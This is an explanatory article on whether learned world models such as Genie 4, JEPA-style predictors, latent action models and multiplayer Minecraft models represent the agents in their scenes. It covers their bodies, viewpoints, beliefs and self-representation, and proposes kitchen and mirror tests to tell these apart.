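# Whether learned world models represent the agents within them

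## What a world model is, and what it means for one to represent an agent

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually from past observations and the actions someone takes in it. The idea dates back to at least 1943, when the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads and try out actions on it first, according to an April 2026 article in Mint. Google's *Ask a Techspert* credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularizing the term in machine learning. Engineers now use world models to train robots, test driving software and generate game-like places that users can explore.

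Those places usually have people in them, such as a pedestrian crossing the road or a colleague reaching for the same tool. To predict such a scene, a model has to predict what these people will do, which depends on what they can see, what they believe and what they want. A model might represent those things internally, or it might have trained on so much video of people that its output looks right without representing them. Researchers don't yet know which is true in general, and it could well turn out that models represent people's bodies but not their beliefs.

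### The basic formula, and three kinds of model

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets the problem up as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard mathematical description of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. At time t the world has a state sₜ. The agent takes an action aₜ, the state changes with probability p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and the agent receives an observation oₜ₊₁, such as a camera image, that shows only part of the new state. A model never receives the state itself. It has the history of observations and actions, and from these it estimates

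p(oₜ₊₁ | o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, aₜ),

the probability of each possible next observation given everything observed and done so far. If the model then takes its own prediction as the next input and predicts again, and keeps going, it produces a rollout: a sequence of future observations or states, made step by step.

Many authors use the term more loosely. Zhu's own definition covers any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, complain that vision researchers judge a world model by the quality of its frames, while reinforcement learning researchers (who train agents by reward) judge it by whether the agent does better at its task. As a result, they write, two papers can both report progress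 on "world models" without having comparable results. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, distinguishes explicit world models, which have a dynamics function that can be run forward, from implicit ones, whose predictive structure is somewhere inside a larger network. The formula above describes the explicit kind.

Explicit models differ in what they output, and some generate video that responds to actions. The current example is Genie 4, which Google DeepMind announced on 27 October 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026). A user describes a place, moves through it with keyboard controls and types further instructions while it runs (NDTV, *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4*, 2026). According to DeepMind's announcement, as quoted by NDTV, a separate Gemini model monitors and steers the scene between the user's inputs. If a generated waiter does something sensible,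 that behavior may therefore come from the video model or from Gemini.

Other models predict only in a latent state, an internal vector that summarises what the model has observed. Most of them follow a design called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). *ActField* (2026) describes the design as an encoder Φ, which turns each image into a latent state, zₜ = Φ(oₜ), and a predictor F, which computes the next state from the current one and the action, ẑₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ, aₜ). Training compares ẑₜ₊₁ with the encoding of the actual next frame. No step turns the prediction back into an image, so nobody can watch it, a drawback that *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes. *H-JEPA* (October 2026) stacks several such predictors, each working over longer stretches of time than the one below, and uses no decoder or reward model.

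A third group of models works inside a planner. In *RoboJEPA* (October 2026), the robot receives an image of the goal, for instance a cup on a shelf. The planner uses a search procedure called the cross-entropy method. It draws many candidate action sequences, uses the world model to predict the latent state each would lead to, scores them by how close that state is to the goal image's latent state, and draws new candidates near the best ones. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan and then plans again. Predicting in latent space makes this fast enough to be practical. For V-JEPA 2-AC, the earlier model that RoboJEPA resembles, *From Generation to Simulation* gives about 16 seconds of planning per action, against about 4 minutes for a comparable planner that generates pixels.

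The groups overlap. RoboJEPA is also a latent predictor. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a single latent model that can either output an action directly or evaluate sampled actions before choosing one. PAN 2, which the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) released on 11 November 2026, predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs video from it, according to *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (WAM, 2026). Depending on the case, the evidence about agents is in footage that anyone can inspect, in vectors that someone has to decode, or in what a robot does.

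### Agents, cameras and users

The formula has one slot for actions, and that slot belongs to the controlled agent, the one whose actions the model receives as input. Every other person, robot or vehicle in the scene is an other agent. Their choices have no slot. They sit inside the transition p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) along with falling cups and running water, and nothing in the mathematics separates a person stepping backwards from a door swinging shut. (Multiplayer models, which take in the actions of several players at once, have more slots, but they still have to predict anyone whose actions they do not receive.)

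The camera need not belong to any agent in the scene. Two of the demonstration prompts on Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page show the difference. The prompt for a dragon race specifies an egocentric view, in which "The camera IS the rider's eyes", and forbids any view of the rider from outside. The prompt for a scene with a saxophonist on a floating platform specifies an exocentric view, from a camera that glides freely over a lake and is "not attached to the man or the platform". This camera has no body, so the saxophonist could not see it, and a correct simulation would not have him look up as it passes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), released on 1 September, goes further and generates views from whatever position and angle the user specifies, including aerial views of a garden from a photograph taken on the ground.

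The user can also change the scene in ways that no inhabitant could, such as making it snow. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (Yue, Huang and colleagues, 2025) groups actions, text commands and trajectories together as "navigation modes". This makes sense for building a controllable generator, but it doesn't distinguish inputs by what they control, which matters when asking about agents. The same kind of input may move a body that others can bump into, move a camera that nobody can see, or change the weather. Google DeepMind lists interactions between users, several independent agents and a shared environment as an ongoing research challenge for Genie 4.

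### A kitchen, and five levels

Suppose a robot is carrying a hot pan across a kitchen. A person stands behind the open fridge door and may not have seen the robot. The robot is the controlled agent and the person is the other agent. The camera might be on the robot's head, or on the ceiling, where it shows neither agent's point of view. A world model receives the recent video and the robot's next actions, and predicts what happens.

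A world model might represent five things about an agent within it. Roughly from easiest to hardest, they are a body that persists, a source of actions, a viewpoint, beliefs and goals, and a representation of itself. The order is only approximate, as will become clear with the hardest ones.

The model first has to represent the person's body. When the fridge door hides most of it from the robot's camera, the model has to keep it in the prediction, so that the same person is standing there in the same shirt when the door closes. Google DeepMind acknowledges that visual details and object permanence can drift in Genie 4, more noticeably as a simulation runs on or the user moves around. Some latent models have improved at tracking what they cannot currently observe. *From Generation to Simulation* reports that UWM-JEPA, a model for partly hidden scenes, reached an accuracy of 0.77 when predicting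 five steps ahead, against 0.53 for an older design with the same number of parameters. That result measures hidden state in general, and a hidden person is harder to track than a hidden cup because the person may have moved in the meantime.

The person is a source of actions because they can step back without being pushed, whereas a pan stays where it is until something moves it. The model therefore has to allow for several futures from the same kitchen, since the person may go on rummaging, shut the door, or step into the robot's path. Many models do this by sampling the next latent state from a distribution, which Oh counts among the basic operating principles of world models. The model also has to separate the person's choices from the robot's. Suppose the robots in its training footage only moved forward once people had stepped aside. The model could learn to associate advancing robots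 with people stepping aside, and then mistakenly predict that this person will move because the robot advances. Oh sets out the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which distinguishes association from intervention. The association, p(y | x), is how often people step aside when robots advance. The intervention, p(y | do(x)), is how likely this person would be to step aside if someone sent the robot forward regardless. These probabilities can differ a great deal.

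Representing a person's viewpoint requires more. The robot's camera can see the pan, but the model has to infer that the person can't, because a steel door is in front of their face. Current systems can do some of the geometry this requires. Atlas can produce the view from a chosen position, presumably including one behind a fridge. MBZUAI says it tested PAN 2 on "viewpoint invariance", among other things, which probably means that the scene stays the same when the camera moves. But both abilities concern cameras, and a model could have them and still generate the person's next movement without taking into account what that person can see.

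What the person can see right now doesn't settle what they know, either. In one version of the kitchen, the person watched the robot pick up the pan and then opened the fridge. In another, they were already behind the door when the robot picked it up. The current frame is identical, down to the angle of the person's head, yet they are likely to wait in the first version and may step back in the second. The person could also falsely believe that the pan is still on the stove, where they saw it a minute ago. Zhu defines a policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of an action given the agent's history h of observations and actions and its task g. The engineers have both h and g for the robot. For the person, h is whatever they saw and heard from where they were standing, g is whatever they came to the fridge for, and the model receives neither. It would have to infer them from the video, and if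 its memory covers only the last few seconds, it may no longer include the moment when the robot picked up the pan.

(The word "belief" also has a technical sense in this literature, which can mislead. In work on POMDPs it means a system's own probability estimate over states it cannot observe, and UWM-JEPA's "belief space" is of that kind. A model can have an excellent belief state in this sense and no representation at all of what the person believes.)

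The last level is the agent's representation of itself. The ordering of the levels is only rough here, because parts of this one are easy. For example, the robot's joint sensors directly give the position of its arm. It is harder to represent what the robot knows and how it appears to and affects others. The robot's own view is also blocked, so an empty-looking space behind the door is not evidence that nobody is there. It cannot tell whether the person has noticed it. The pan extends its body by about thirty centimetres of hot metal. A model that handled this level would represent these as facts about the robot, separate from facts about the kitchen. The level applies only where some agent can be the "self". A video generator that shows the kitchen from the ceiling may represent the robot very well, but only as another agent in the scene.

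Surveys tend to separate the physical part of a scene like this from the social or mental part. Chu and colleagues place robotic manipulation and egocentric video under the laws of the physical world, and beliefs, goals and norms under those of the social world, though they add that real systems mix the two. Yue and colleagues distinguish a physical world model from a "mental" one that holds an agent's intentions and preferences, and they suggest the mental kind may emerge in later generations of the physical kind. The kitchen scene requires both, because whether the pan hits anyone depends on its momentum and on what the person thinks is behind them.

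### Depicting and representing

A model depicts an agent when the agent looks right in the pixels it generates. Most claims that developers make for their systems are about depiction. NDTV quotes DeepMind's statement that Genie 4's people "move naturally" and "respond organically to their environments", which describes the footage. TechRadar objects in *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* (2026) that a model can convincingly show a ball rolling down a hill without modeling any physics.

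A video model may depict a person's reaction convincingly without representing their viewpoint. Plenty of video shows someone flinching as a hot pan comes near, and a model trained on it may generate the flinch whenever a pan and a person come close together, even if a fridge door blocks the person's view. If the model represented the person's viewpoint, the flinch would depend on whether they could see the pan. Conversely, a latent predictor doesn't generate video but might still carry an accurate estimate of where the person is looking.

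Yue and colleagues provide notation for this distinction. They describe a video model as an internal state that evolves, Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Iₜ), where I stands for the inputs, plus a renderer that turns the state into a frame, Vₜ₊₁ = R(Sₜ₊₁). In this notation, a model depicts an agent in V and represents it in S. They include agents' intents in what S and F capture, but this is part of their definition of a world model and isn't based on measurement. They also concede that in practice the network is a single mapping from inputs to video with the state implicit in it, so researchers cannot simply extract S and inspect it.

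One needs indirect tests instead, and three criteria seem reasonable.

The information should be readable from the model's internal state. To test this, a researcher trains a probe, a small model that takes the internal activations and outputs some quantity, such as whether the person has seen the pan. A successful probe is limited evidence that the model represents this, because if the activations preserve most of the image, a powerful enough probe could work out the line of sight by itself. The training objective also matters. *From Generation to Simulation* cites a probing study in which training video models to predict, rather than reconstruct, made their latent states informative about actions.

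The model should also use the information. A researcher can test this with an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations, and check whether the output changes as predicted. If "has seen the pan" is changed to "has not", the predicted person should stop waiting and step back. In a well-known precedent, a language model learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. According to Mint, researchers in 2023 found the state of the board inside the network, including the parts that stored the colour of individual pieces, and changed how the model played on by changing those parts. The information about the board was therefore both readable and used. In a planner, the prediction must also affect which action the robot chooses, and the safety of a robot in a real kitchen depends on this as much as on the prediction itself. RoboJEPA's score depends on how close the prediction comes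 to the goal image, so even if a model predicted the person's movements perfectly, the robot would still take the same route if a collision on the way made no difference to the final image.

Finally, the representation should hold in new situations. A model could learn from ordinary kitchen video that people at open fridges step backwards. This rule would be readable, drive the model's predictions, and be right much of the time. A test can expose it by changing something that breaks the rule and leaving the rest of the scene alone, such as by giving the fridge a glass door. The shapes and positions are the same as before, but the person can now see the pan coming, and only a model that represents what they can see should predict something different.

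## How a model separates the controlled agent from everything else

When the kitchen robot moves, the world model receives a record of its motor commands along with the video. It receives no such record for the person behind the fridge door. This difference is the main reason a world model might treat the robot as a different kind of thing from everyone else. Most internet video has no record of anyone's commands, which makes the distinction much harder to draw.

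### What the action input does

The kind of planner used in RoboJEPA searches only over the robot's own next actions. *DWM* (2026) describes this procedure as keeping all past observations and actions fixed during the search. The planner can compare a future in which the robot turns left with one in which it stops, but it cannot specify that the person turns left, because the predictor determines what the person does.

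During training, the action input also helps the model work out which changes the robot caused. Suppose the data contain many similar moments, and the robot moved its arm left in some of them and right in others. The arm's later position differs between the two groups. The wall clock's doesn't, and the person's varies within both groups for reasons of their own. Roughly, the part of the next state that depends on the action is

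E[zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ] − E[zₜ₊₁ | zₜ],

the expected next state given this action, minus the expected next state averaged over the actions the robot usually takes in that situation. Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, call this a direct statistical cue, and add that a model need not represent the distinction explicitly. It could predict the arm and the person equally well from one tangled vector. DWM builds the distinction in. According to *ActSWM* (2026), it separates effects that do not depend on the action from a remainder that the action drives.

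Even so, this doesn't pick out a body. The robot's actions affect its arm, but also the pan in its gripper, its shadow, and a person who steps back because it is coming. That person's movement belongs with the action-driven changes, whereas the same step backwards to look for the milk does not. A model could separate the effects of the robot's actions perfectly and still have no boundary between the robot's body and anyone else's. (Multiplayer models have a related problem, since one player's commands may leak into another player's view.)

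### Inferring actions from video alone

Latent action models try to recover the missing commands from the video. Many of them build on LAPO, a 2024 method by Dominik Schmidt and Minqi Jiang. Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, set out how it trains two networks together:

1. An inverse dynamics model takes two successive frames, oₜ and oₜ₊₁, and outputs a code zₜ.
2. A forward dynamics model takes the first frame and the code, but not the second frame, and predicts the second frame as ôₜ₊₁.
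3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error ‖ôₜ₊₁ − oₜ₊₁‖².

An inverse model encodes the change between two video frames as a small code, and a forward model predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. Because the forward model already has the first frame, the code helps only with what that frame doesn't determine. The code is also too small to hold a copy of the second frame, so the inverse model has to compress the change. If only one thing in the video moves by choice, the shortest description of the change is what that thing did. Engineers can then run the inverse model over unlabelled video to assign a code to every transition, train a policy to output codes, and use a few labelled examples to train a decoder from codes to real commands.

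Bruce, Dennis and colleagues used latent actions in the original *Genie* (2024), the ancestor of Genie 4. Genie had a small set of discrete codes that made 2D platform games playable, according to *Action Transfer Across Character Body Plans in Latent-Action World Models* (2026). The player chooses a code and the model generates what follows. Platform games suit the method well because they have one main character and few buttons.

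### When the code contains someone else's movement

The method works less well for a kitchen filmed from the ceiling. Suppose the person swings the fridge door shut while the robot moves its gripper by two centimetres. The error in step 3 covers every pixel, and the door takes up many more of them than the gripper. The first frame doesn't show that the door is about to move, so including the door in the code reduces the error much more than including the gripper. If there isn't room for both, training favours the door. Fechner and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhang, Pearce and others (2025), which found that linear versions of these models behave like principal component analysis on the change between frames, so the code stores whatever varies most, regardless of who caused it.

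Nam and colleagues argue that the problem is built into learning from video alone. They write the change in the image as

Δxₜ = R(sₜ, F(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ), ξₜ).

Here a is the controlled action and ξ is every other source of change, including the camera, the background and anyone else who is moving. F gives the resulting physical change, and R gives its appearance in the image. To recover a from Δx, a model would have to invert both functions, but neither has a unique inverse in general. Different physical changes can look the same. For example, a person in front of a blank wall gets larger in the robot's camera whether they walk towards the robot or the robot rolls towards them. Different actions can also cause the same physical change. If the robot and the person are both holding the pan, it moves left whichever one is pulling.

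This notation has no separate symbol for the person, who is included in ξ along with camera shake. The researchers decide which action to treat as the controlled one. In footage of two people carrying a table, for example, they could choose either person's actions, because nothing in the video identifies one of them as the agent.

Most measurements of the damage use the Distracting Control Suite, in which simulated bodies move in front of real background videos while the camera shakes and colours change. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, tested LAPO on this suite and found that it struggled. They argue that shrinking the code, the usual way to keep out irrelevant information, can backfire because background motion may be easier to encode than the action. They instead enlarged the code from 128 to 8,192 dimensions,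 which gave it room for both. With this and some other changes, a linear probe could read the true actions from the code eight times more accurately, though the agents trained on these codes improved at most twofold. The agents' performance improved most, by 4.2 times on average, when the researchers supplied the true actions as labels for 2.5% of the data during training.

Fechner and colleagues looked for supervision that takes less work to collect. Someone draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and an off-the-shelf segmentation model finds the agent's pixels in the rest of the video. The error in step 3 then counts only those pixels, so predicting background motion no longer reduces it. They tested this on four simulated bodies (a cheetah, a walker, a hopper and a humanoid), with 9 million training transitions. For ordinary LAPO, the probe's error was 0.30 of the variance in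 the true actions without distractors and 0.51 with them, and the resulting agents' scores fell from 24% of an expert's score to 8%. With masking, the probe's error was 0.21 without distractors and 0.23 with them, and the agents scored 49% and 36%. A comparison method trained on 128,000 true action labels did better with distractors, at 57%. They also mapped which pixels influenced the code for the cheetah. In LAPO these were mostly in the background, and in the masked version they were on the cheetah's body and where it touched the ground.

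This is good evidence that the code can follow one agent if someone specifies which one. Fechner and colleagues suggest that different masks could produce separate codes for several agents in the same video, but they leave this to future work. Their distractors are also easier to separate from the agent than a person would be. The formal framework they use assumes that everything outside the agent's control changes independently of its actions. This holds for a background video but not for a person who reacts to the agent, for example by stepping away from a hot pan it is carrying.

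Another approach is to divide the scene into objects first. In *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025), LAPO's performance fell by a factor of 2.7 with moving backgrounds and 4.4 with further distractors, and a version with object "slots" kept an advantage of about 50% in both cases. Fechner and colleagues got mixed results with slots. With distractors, slots did worse than plain LAPO on the simulated bodies (5% of the expert's score against 8%) but better on robot arm tasks (83% success against 64%). *Latent Particle World Models* (2026) gives every tracked element of the scene its own code, because a single code for the whole frame can't separate, say, several enemies moving independently in a Mario game. The model also learns which codes are likely for each element in the current state, and samples from these when it generates a rollout. It therefore supplies something like actions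 for other agents. But a falling cup would also get a code, so having one doesn't distinguish an agent from any other moving object.

Sometimes researchers want the code to include other people's movements. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on ordinary internet video, in which people come and go and no single body is the agent throughout. Their continuous codes captured a man walking into a scene, though not the exact colour of his shirt. When the researchers applied the code from a video of a man moving left to a video of a flying ball, the ball stopped and moved left. When they applied a walking man's code to a video of two people, only the person nearest to the walking man's position in the frame began to move. These are individual demonstrations without success rates, but they fit the researchers' conclusion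 that the codes describe motion at a location relative to the camera. Such a code specifies how whatever is at that location moves, but not whose movement it was originally.

To steer a robot with this model, Garrido and colleagues trained a small controller that turns robot commands into codes. The controller needed recent frames as well as the command, because the right code depends on where the robot appears in the picture. When given only commands, it learned to output codes that produced no movement. With the frames included, the system planned about as well as V-JEPA 2-AC, which was trained with known actions from the start. The robot became the controlled agent only at this stage, when the controller was trained on video paired with the robot's commands.

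### Conditioning on a whole body

Action inputs differ in how much of a body they describe. A "forward" key doesn't specify arm movements, and the agent it moves could be a point with no body. At the other extreme, Bai, Tran and colleagues' *Whole-Body Conditioned Egocentric Video Prediction* (2025) presents PEVA, a model that takes a person's whole-body movements as input and predicts the video from that person's point of view.

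A model that takes body pose as input has to learn how posture affects the view. Bending at the waist lowers the camera and tilts it towards the floor, and raising an arm may bring a hand into the frame. Turning the head shifts the whole picture, although nothing in the room has moved. Learning these effects should make it easier for the model to tell whose hands are whose. If two right hands reach across a counter and the pose input accounts for one of them, the other must be someone else's.

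But the model is given the posture and doesn't have to infer it. If it draws the hands in the right place, this is evidence it has learned how postures look from the body's own viewpoint, which is a fairly limited kind of self-representation. Training also does little to make it represent parts of the body that stay out of view, such as the face, unless they cast a shadow or knock something over.

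*WLA³* (2026) combines body signals with latent actions. It writes the state as sₜ = (Iₜ, rₜ, e), where I is the camera images, r is the recorded state of the body and e is a profile of the type of body. An encoder infers the latent action from changes in both the images and the body state, and training sometimes withholds part of this input so that the encoder learns to work without it. Body signals tie the latent action to one particular body, but in footage that lacks them, the latent action could presumably include someone else's movement again.

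### A robot that finds its own body

"Self-representation" can mean three different things. A robot may distinguish its own body from the other bodies in view. It may represent properties of its body that it cannot see directly. Or a video model may generate a person who behaves as though he has a mental picture of himself, but this self is the character's and not the controlled agent's. A system could do any one of these without the other two.

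Telling bodies apart is the easiest kind of separation to test. Suppose the kitchen robot gets its video from the ceiling camera, which shows two bodies. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns which body is the robot's, without labels or a description of the robot's appearance. It relies on proprioception, a body's internal sense of its own posture, which in a robot comes from joint sensors.

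A fixed camera filmed a Unitree G1 humanoid, which has 29 joint angles, while a person moved about in the same scene. Segmentation software cut out the two silhouettes in each frame, and the system normalised their position and size so that neither could be used to identify the robot. One encoder turns the joint angles and the robot's heading into a vector, f. Another turns each silhouette into a vector, and the system identifies the robot as the silhouette whose vector is more similar to f.

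Training depends on timing. The robot's current posture should match one of the two silhouettes in the current frame, and it probably won't match either silhouette in a frame from another moment. For each frame i, the system averages the two silhouette vectors, giving much more weight to the one closer to fᵢ, and calls the result gᵢ. It then minimises

L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(fᵢ·gᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(fᵢ·gⱼ / τ) ]

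over batches of B = 32 frames, where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The loss is low when each posture matches its own frame better than the other 31. Putting the weight on the person's silhouette doesn't achieve this, because the person's shape changes independently of the robot's joints.

The system chose correctly on 99.69% of held-out frames from a dataset of 25,667 real frames. It might have done this by learning what robots look like, so Chen and colleagues also trained and tested it on 9,000 simulated frames with two identical humanoids, where it scored 99.50%. Guessing would give 50%. They gave the same scenes and joint angles to general vision-language models, which take in both images and text. GPT-5.5 scored 43% with a person and 62% with a second robot, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 63% and 59%. Those models had no practice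 with this robot, while the system had trained on thousands of frames of it, so the comparison mostly shows that general visual ability isn't enough for this task.

The test is also quite easy. Every frame contains the robot and exactly one other body, and the system always picks the better match, so it would pick one even if the robot were absent. The simulated frames pair robots from separate pools of samples, so neither robot responds to the other. If an identical robot copied the first one's posture and heading, the system would have almost nothing to distinguish them by, because it discards position.

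Chen and colleagues then used the chosen silhouettes to train a self-model, which takes the robot's joint state and a point in space and predicts whether the robot's body occupies that point. Its predictions overlapped with the true body at 0.902 (where 1 is a perfect match), the same as with perfect labels. To test how much this result depended on the first stage, they swapped some of the robot's silhouettes for the other body's. The overlap was 0.867 with 90% of the silhouettes correct, 0.716 with 70%, and 0.107 with 50%. Even mild corruption produced extra volume where the other body stood, so a robot with this error would treat part of a bystander as itself.

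The self-model was accurate enough for the robot to reach a small light on a table in 44 of 50 trials, and one through a hole in a board in 10 of 14. The self-model covers only geometry, not weight or balance, and it doesn't predict what other agents will do. It could serve as the part of a full world model that represents the robot's own body.

Whether that body should include the hot pan depends on where one draws the boundary. In a conceptual paper, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) define the self by reliable control and predictability. By that definition, the pan is part of the robot while the robot holds it, which is useful for avoiding collisions. They add that an agent's self may come to include other agents that coordinate reliably with it, and that this could lead it to care about them. In a kitchen,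 however, the robot could come to treat a person who has always stepped aside for it as something it controls, and so be unprepared if that person doesn't move.

### A hidden colour and a mirror

A robot can't detect its own colour with joint sensors. *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models could work out a robot's colour from its reflection. Each model steered a simulated humanoid from a first-person view in which the robot's colour was never directly visible. To succeed, the model had to look in a mirror, identify the robot's colour, and select the matching cube from three. Eight models each played 21 episodes per condition, with at most 100 steps per episode. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the models chose the right cube.

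| Model | Mirror | No mirror | Mirror and false statement | Mirror and other robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 52 | 14 | 67 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71 | 14 | 43 | 67 |
| Gemma4 26B | 57 | 10 | 29 | 19 |
| Gemma4 31B | 57 | 5 | 33 | 38 |
| GPT 5.1 | 52 | 19 | 52 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 38 | 38 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43 | 10 | 33 | 38 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 10 | 0 | 24 | 33 |

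The first two columns come close to a counterfactual pair, two test cases that are identical except for one factor. Qwen 3.6 Plus dropped from 71% to 14% when the mirror disappeared, so it must have been using the reflection. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped only from 43% to 38%, and its score with the mirror may be little more than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still got 52% without a mirror, when it had no way to see its colour. A random choice among three cubes gives 33%, and with 21 episodes luck could almost account for the difference. It also named a colour for itself in every one of those episodes, on no evidence. (Some scores are below 33% because an episode counted as a failure if the model never chose. Ministral with a mirror was right in two thirds of the few episodes it finished.)

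In the third condition, the system prompt described the model as a robot of the wrong colour. Claude's score fell from 90% to 14%, with the robot going to the wrong cube even though the mirror came into view in every episode. Ziliotto and colleagues interpret this as a failure to put visual evidence above a false statement, but the model may have been deferring to the system prompt, as developers train models to do.

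When other robots were moving too, the model had to work out which reflection was its own. The best way is to move and watch which reflection moves too, much as Chen and colleagues' system matches postures to silhouettes. Three models scored at least 67%. In a fifth condition, where clutter partly hid the reflections, Claude scored 48% and no other model scored above 24%. The clutter may not be the main cause of these low scores, because the prompt for that condition asked the models to explore the room and observe the other robots, but not to identify their own colour, and many of the failures were non-answers.

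None of these eight systems is a world model. Ziliotto and colleagues suggest action-conditioned world models as a next step, and these might help. An agent with such a model could predict how its own reflection will change when it turns left, then turn left and check which reflection changes that way.

### A generated person with a mark on his forehead

The remaining sense of self-representation is whether a model represents what the people it generates know about themselves, when nobody controls those people. For example, a video model that generates a man at a dressing table may or may not represent what he knows about his own face.

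The mirror test used on animals suggests a way to find out whether a model separates the controlled agent from everything else. The psychologist Gordon Gallup reported in 1970 that chimpanzees can use mirrors to direct behavior at their own bodies. In the standard version of the test, an experimenter marks the animal where it can't see the mark directly, then gives it a mirror and watches whether it touches the mark. Ziliotto and colleagues note that researchers still dispute what passing means, since an animal might pass by matching what it feels to what it sees, without any richer idea of itself.

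The following version for video models is an illustration. The prompt describes a man who sits down at a dressing table with a blue smudge on his forehead that he doesn't know about. There are four variants, with or without the smudge, and with the mirror facing him or turned to the wall. A researcher generates 100 videos of each and counts how often he touches his forehead. People touch their faces in front of mirrors anyway, so the useful number is

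D = [p(smudge, mirror) − p(smudge, no mirror)] − [p(clean, mirror) − p(clean, no mirror)],

where p is the proportion of videos in which he touches it. If the proportions were 60%, 5%, 10% and 5%, D would be 50 percentage points. A correct reflection of the smudge wouldn't count towards this, because it only shows that the model has learned how mirrors look.

A high D would still be weak evidence. There is plenty of footage of people wiping their faces at mirrors, and the model could have learned that a smudge and a mirror in the same shot lead to wiping. Further variants could separate this from the real thing. One could angle the mirror so that the viewer sees the smudge in it and the man doesn't. One could replace the mirror with a window and put a second man behind it who has a smudge of his own, while the first man's face is clean. Or the man could paint the smudge on himself at the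 start, as part of a costume, so that the mirror tells him nothing new. If the model has only learned the association, he'll probably reach for his forehead in most of these. If it represents what he knows about his own face, he should leave it alone in all three. (His false beliefs about the rest of the world, such as where he left the towel, would need tests of their own.)

The man also has to be an agent the user does not control. If a user is steering his hands, the user decides whether he touches his forehead, so the result is not evidence of what the model represents.

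## Other agents as persistent bodies in a shared world

If the kitchen robot turns to the sink and back, its world model should still place the person behind the fridge door, or at the table if they walked there in the meantime. The most direct tests use multiplayer world models, which generate a separate first-person video for each of several players in the same place. A researcher can send two players apart, bring them back together, and check whether each player's video still contains the other.

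Most of these models simulate Minecraft, a game in which players walk around a landscape of cube-shaped blocks that they can place or destroy. When Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, the predecessor of Genie 4, in 2025, it listed interactions between several independent agents in a shared environment as an open research challenge. The tests of multiplayer models are easier than the kitchen in one respect. The model receives every player's commands, so it has to predict only where those commands have taken a hidden player, not what the player will choose to do.

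### One distribution for all the views

Call the two players Alpha and Bravo, and let hᴬₜ and hᴮₜ stand for everything each has observed and done up to time t. A multiplayer model such as the one that Savva, Michel and colleagues (2026) present in *Solaris* estimates

p(oᴬₜ₊₁, oᴮₜ₊₁ | hᴬₜ, hᴮₜ),

the probability of each possible pair of next views, given both histories. Each further player adds one more view and one more history.

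It would be simpler to run a single-player model once for each player, which amounts to replacing the joint probability with a product:

p(oᴬₜ₊₁ | hᴬₜ) × p(oᴮₜ₊₁ | hᴮₜ).

*OverSeer* (Li, Ng et al., 2026) explains why this fails. Each factor depends on only one player's history, so nothing makes the two videos agree where they overlap, or keeps a place the same when one player arrives after the other has seen it. The same problem affects the players' bodies. If Bravo walks behind a wall while Alpha is looking elsewhere, Alpha's model receives neither Bravo's commands nor Bravo's video. When Alpha looks around, the model has no information about where to put Bravo and may leave Bravo out.

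Giving both histories to both models would help, but they would still make separate random choices. Suppose both players turn towards ground that neither has seen, where a tree, a pond and a boulder are equally likely. Two separate draws match only a third of the time, even though each video looks fine on its own. A correct joint model in effect draws one state of the world, s, and shows it from both positions. Leaving out the time subscripts,

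p(oᴬ, oᴮ | hᴬ, hᴮ) = Σₛ p(s | hᴬ, hᴮ) p(oᴬ | s) p(oᴮ | s).

This becomes a simple product only if the two histories already settle everything the players are about to see.

*MultiWorldBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of Minecraft tests, includes a case where two players try to place different blocks, one gold and one diamond, on the same square at the same moment. A single-player variant of Solaris, which appears to generate each video independently, showed each player their own block in place. It failed all 30 such cases. The multiplayer version passed five, so joint prediction helps but is still far from solving the problem.

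### Sharing information between the videos

Models like Solaris divide video into tokens, vectors that each describe a small patch of the picture. In an attention layer, each token takes in information from other tokens. To build Solaris, Savva and colleagues started from a single-player model and put both players' tokens into the same attention layers, with a learned label on each token showing whose it is. The rest of the network processes the players separately. They trained Solaris on 12.64 million frames of pre-programmed bots building, fighting, mining and exploring together, with half the frames from each player.

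A vision-language model evaluated Solaris by answering questions about its generated videos. In the "grounding" test, two players face each other, and one turns away and back while the other keeps watching. Solaris passed 62.5% of the time. In the "memory" test, both turn away and back, and it passed 37.5% of the time. The stricter scoring of the memory test could explain the whole difference, because both players must find their partner again, rather than only one. Two independent successes at 62.5% would occur together 39% of the time. The gap therefore doesn't establish that players persist better when another player is watching.

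Solaris's short context is a better reason to expect errors when no player is watching. The model attends to only the last 24 frames, or 1.2 seconds of play, plus each player's own opening frame. Savva and colleagues acknowledge that once players leave each other's view, the model loses their shared state and their paths begin to diverge.

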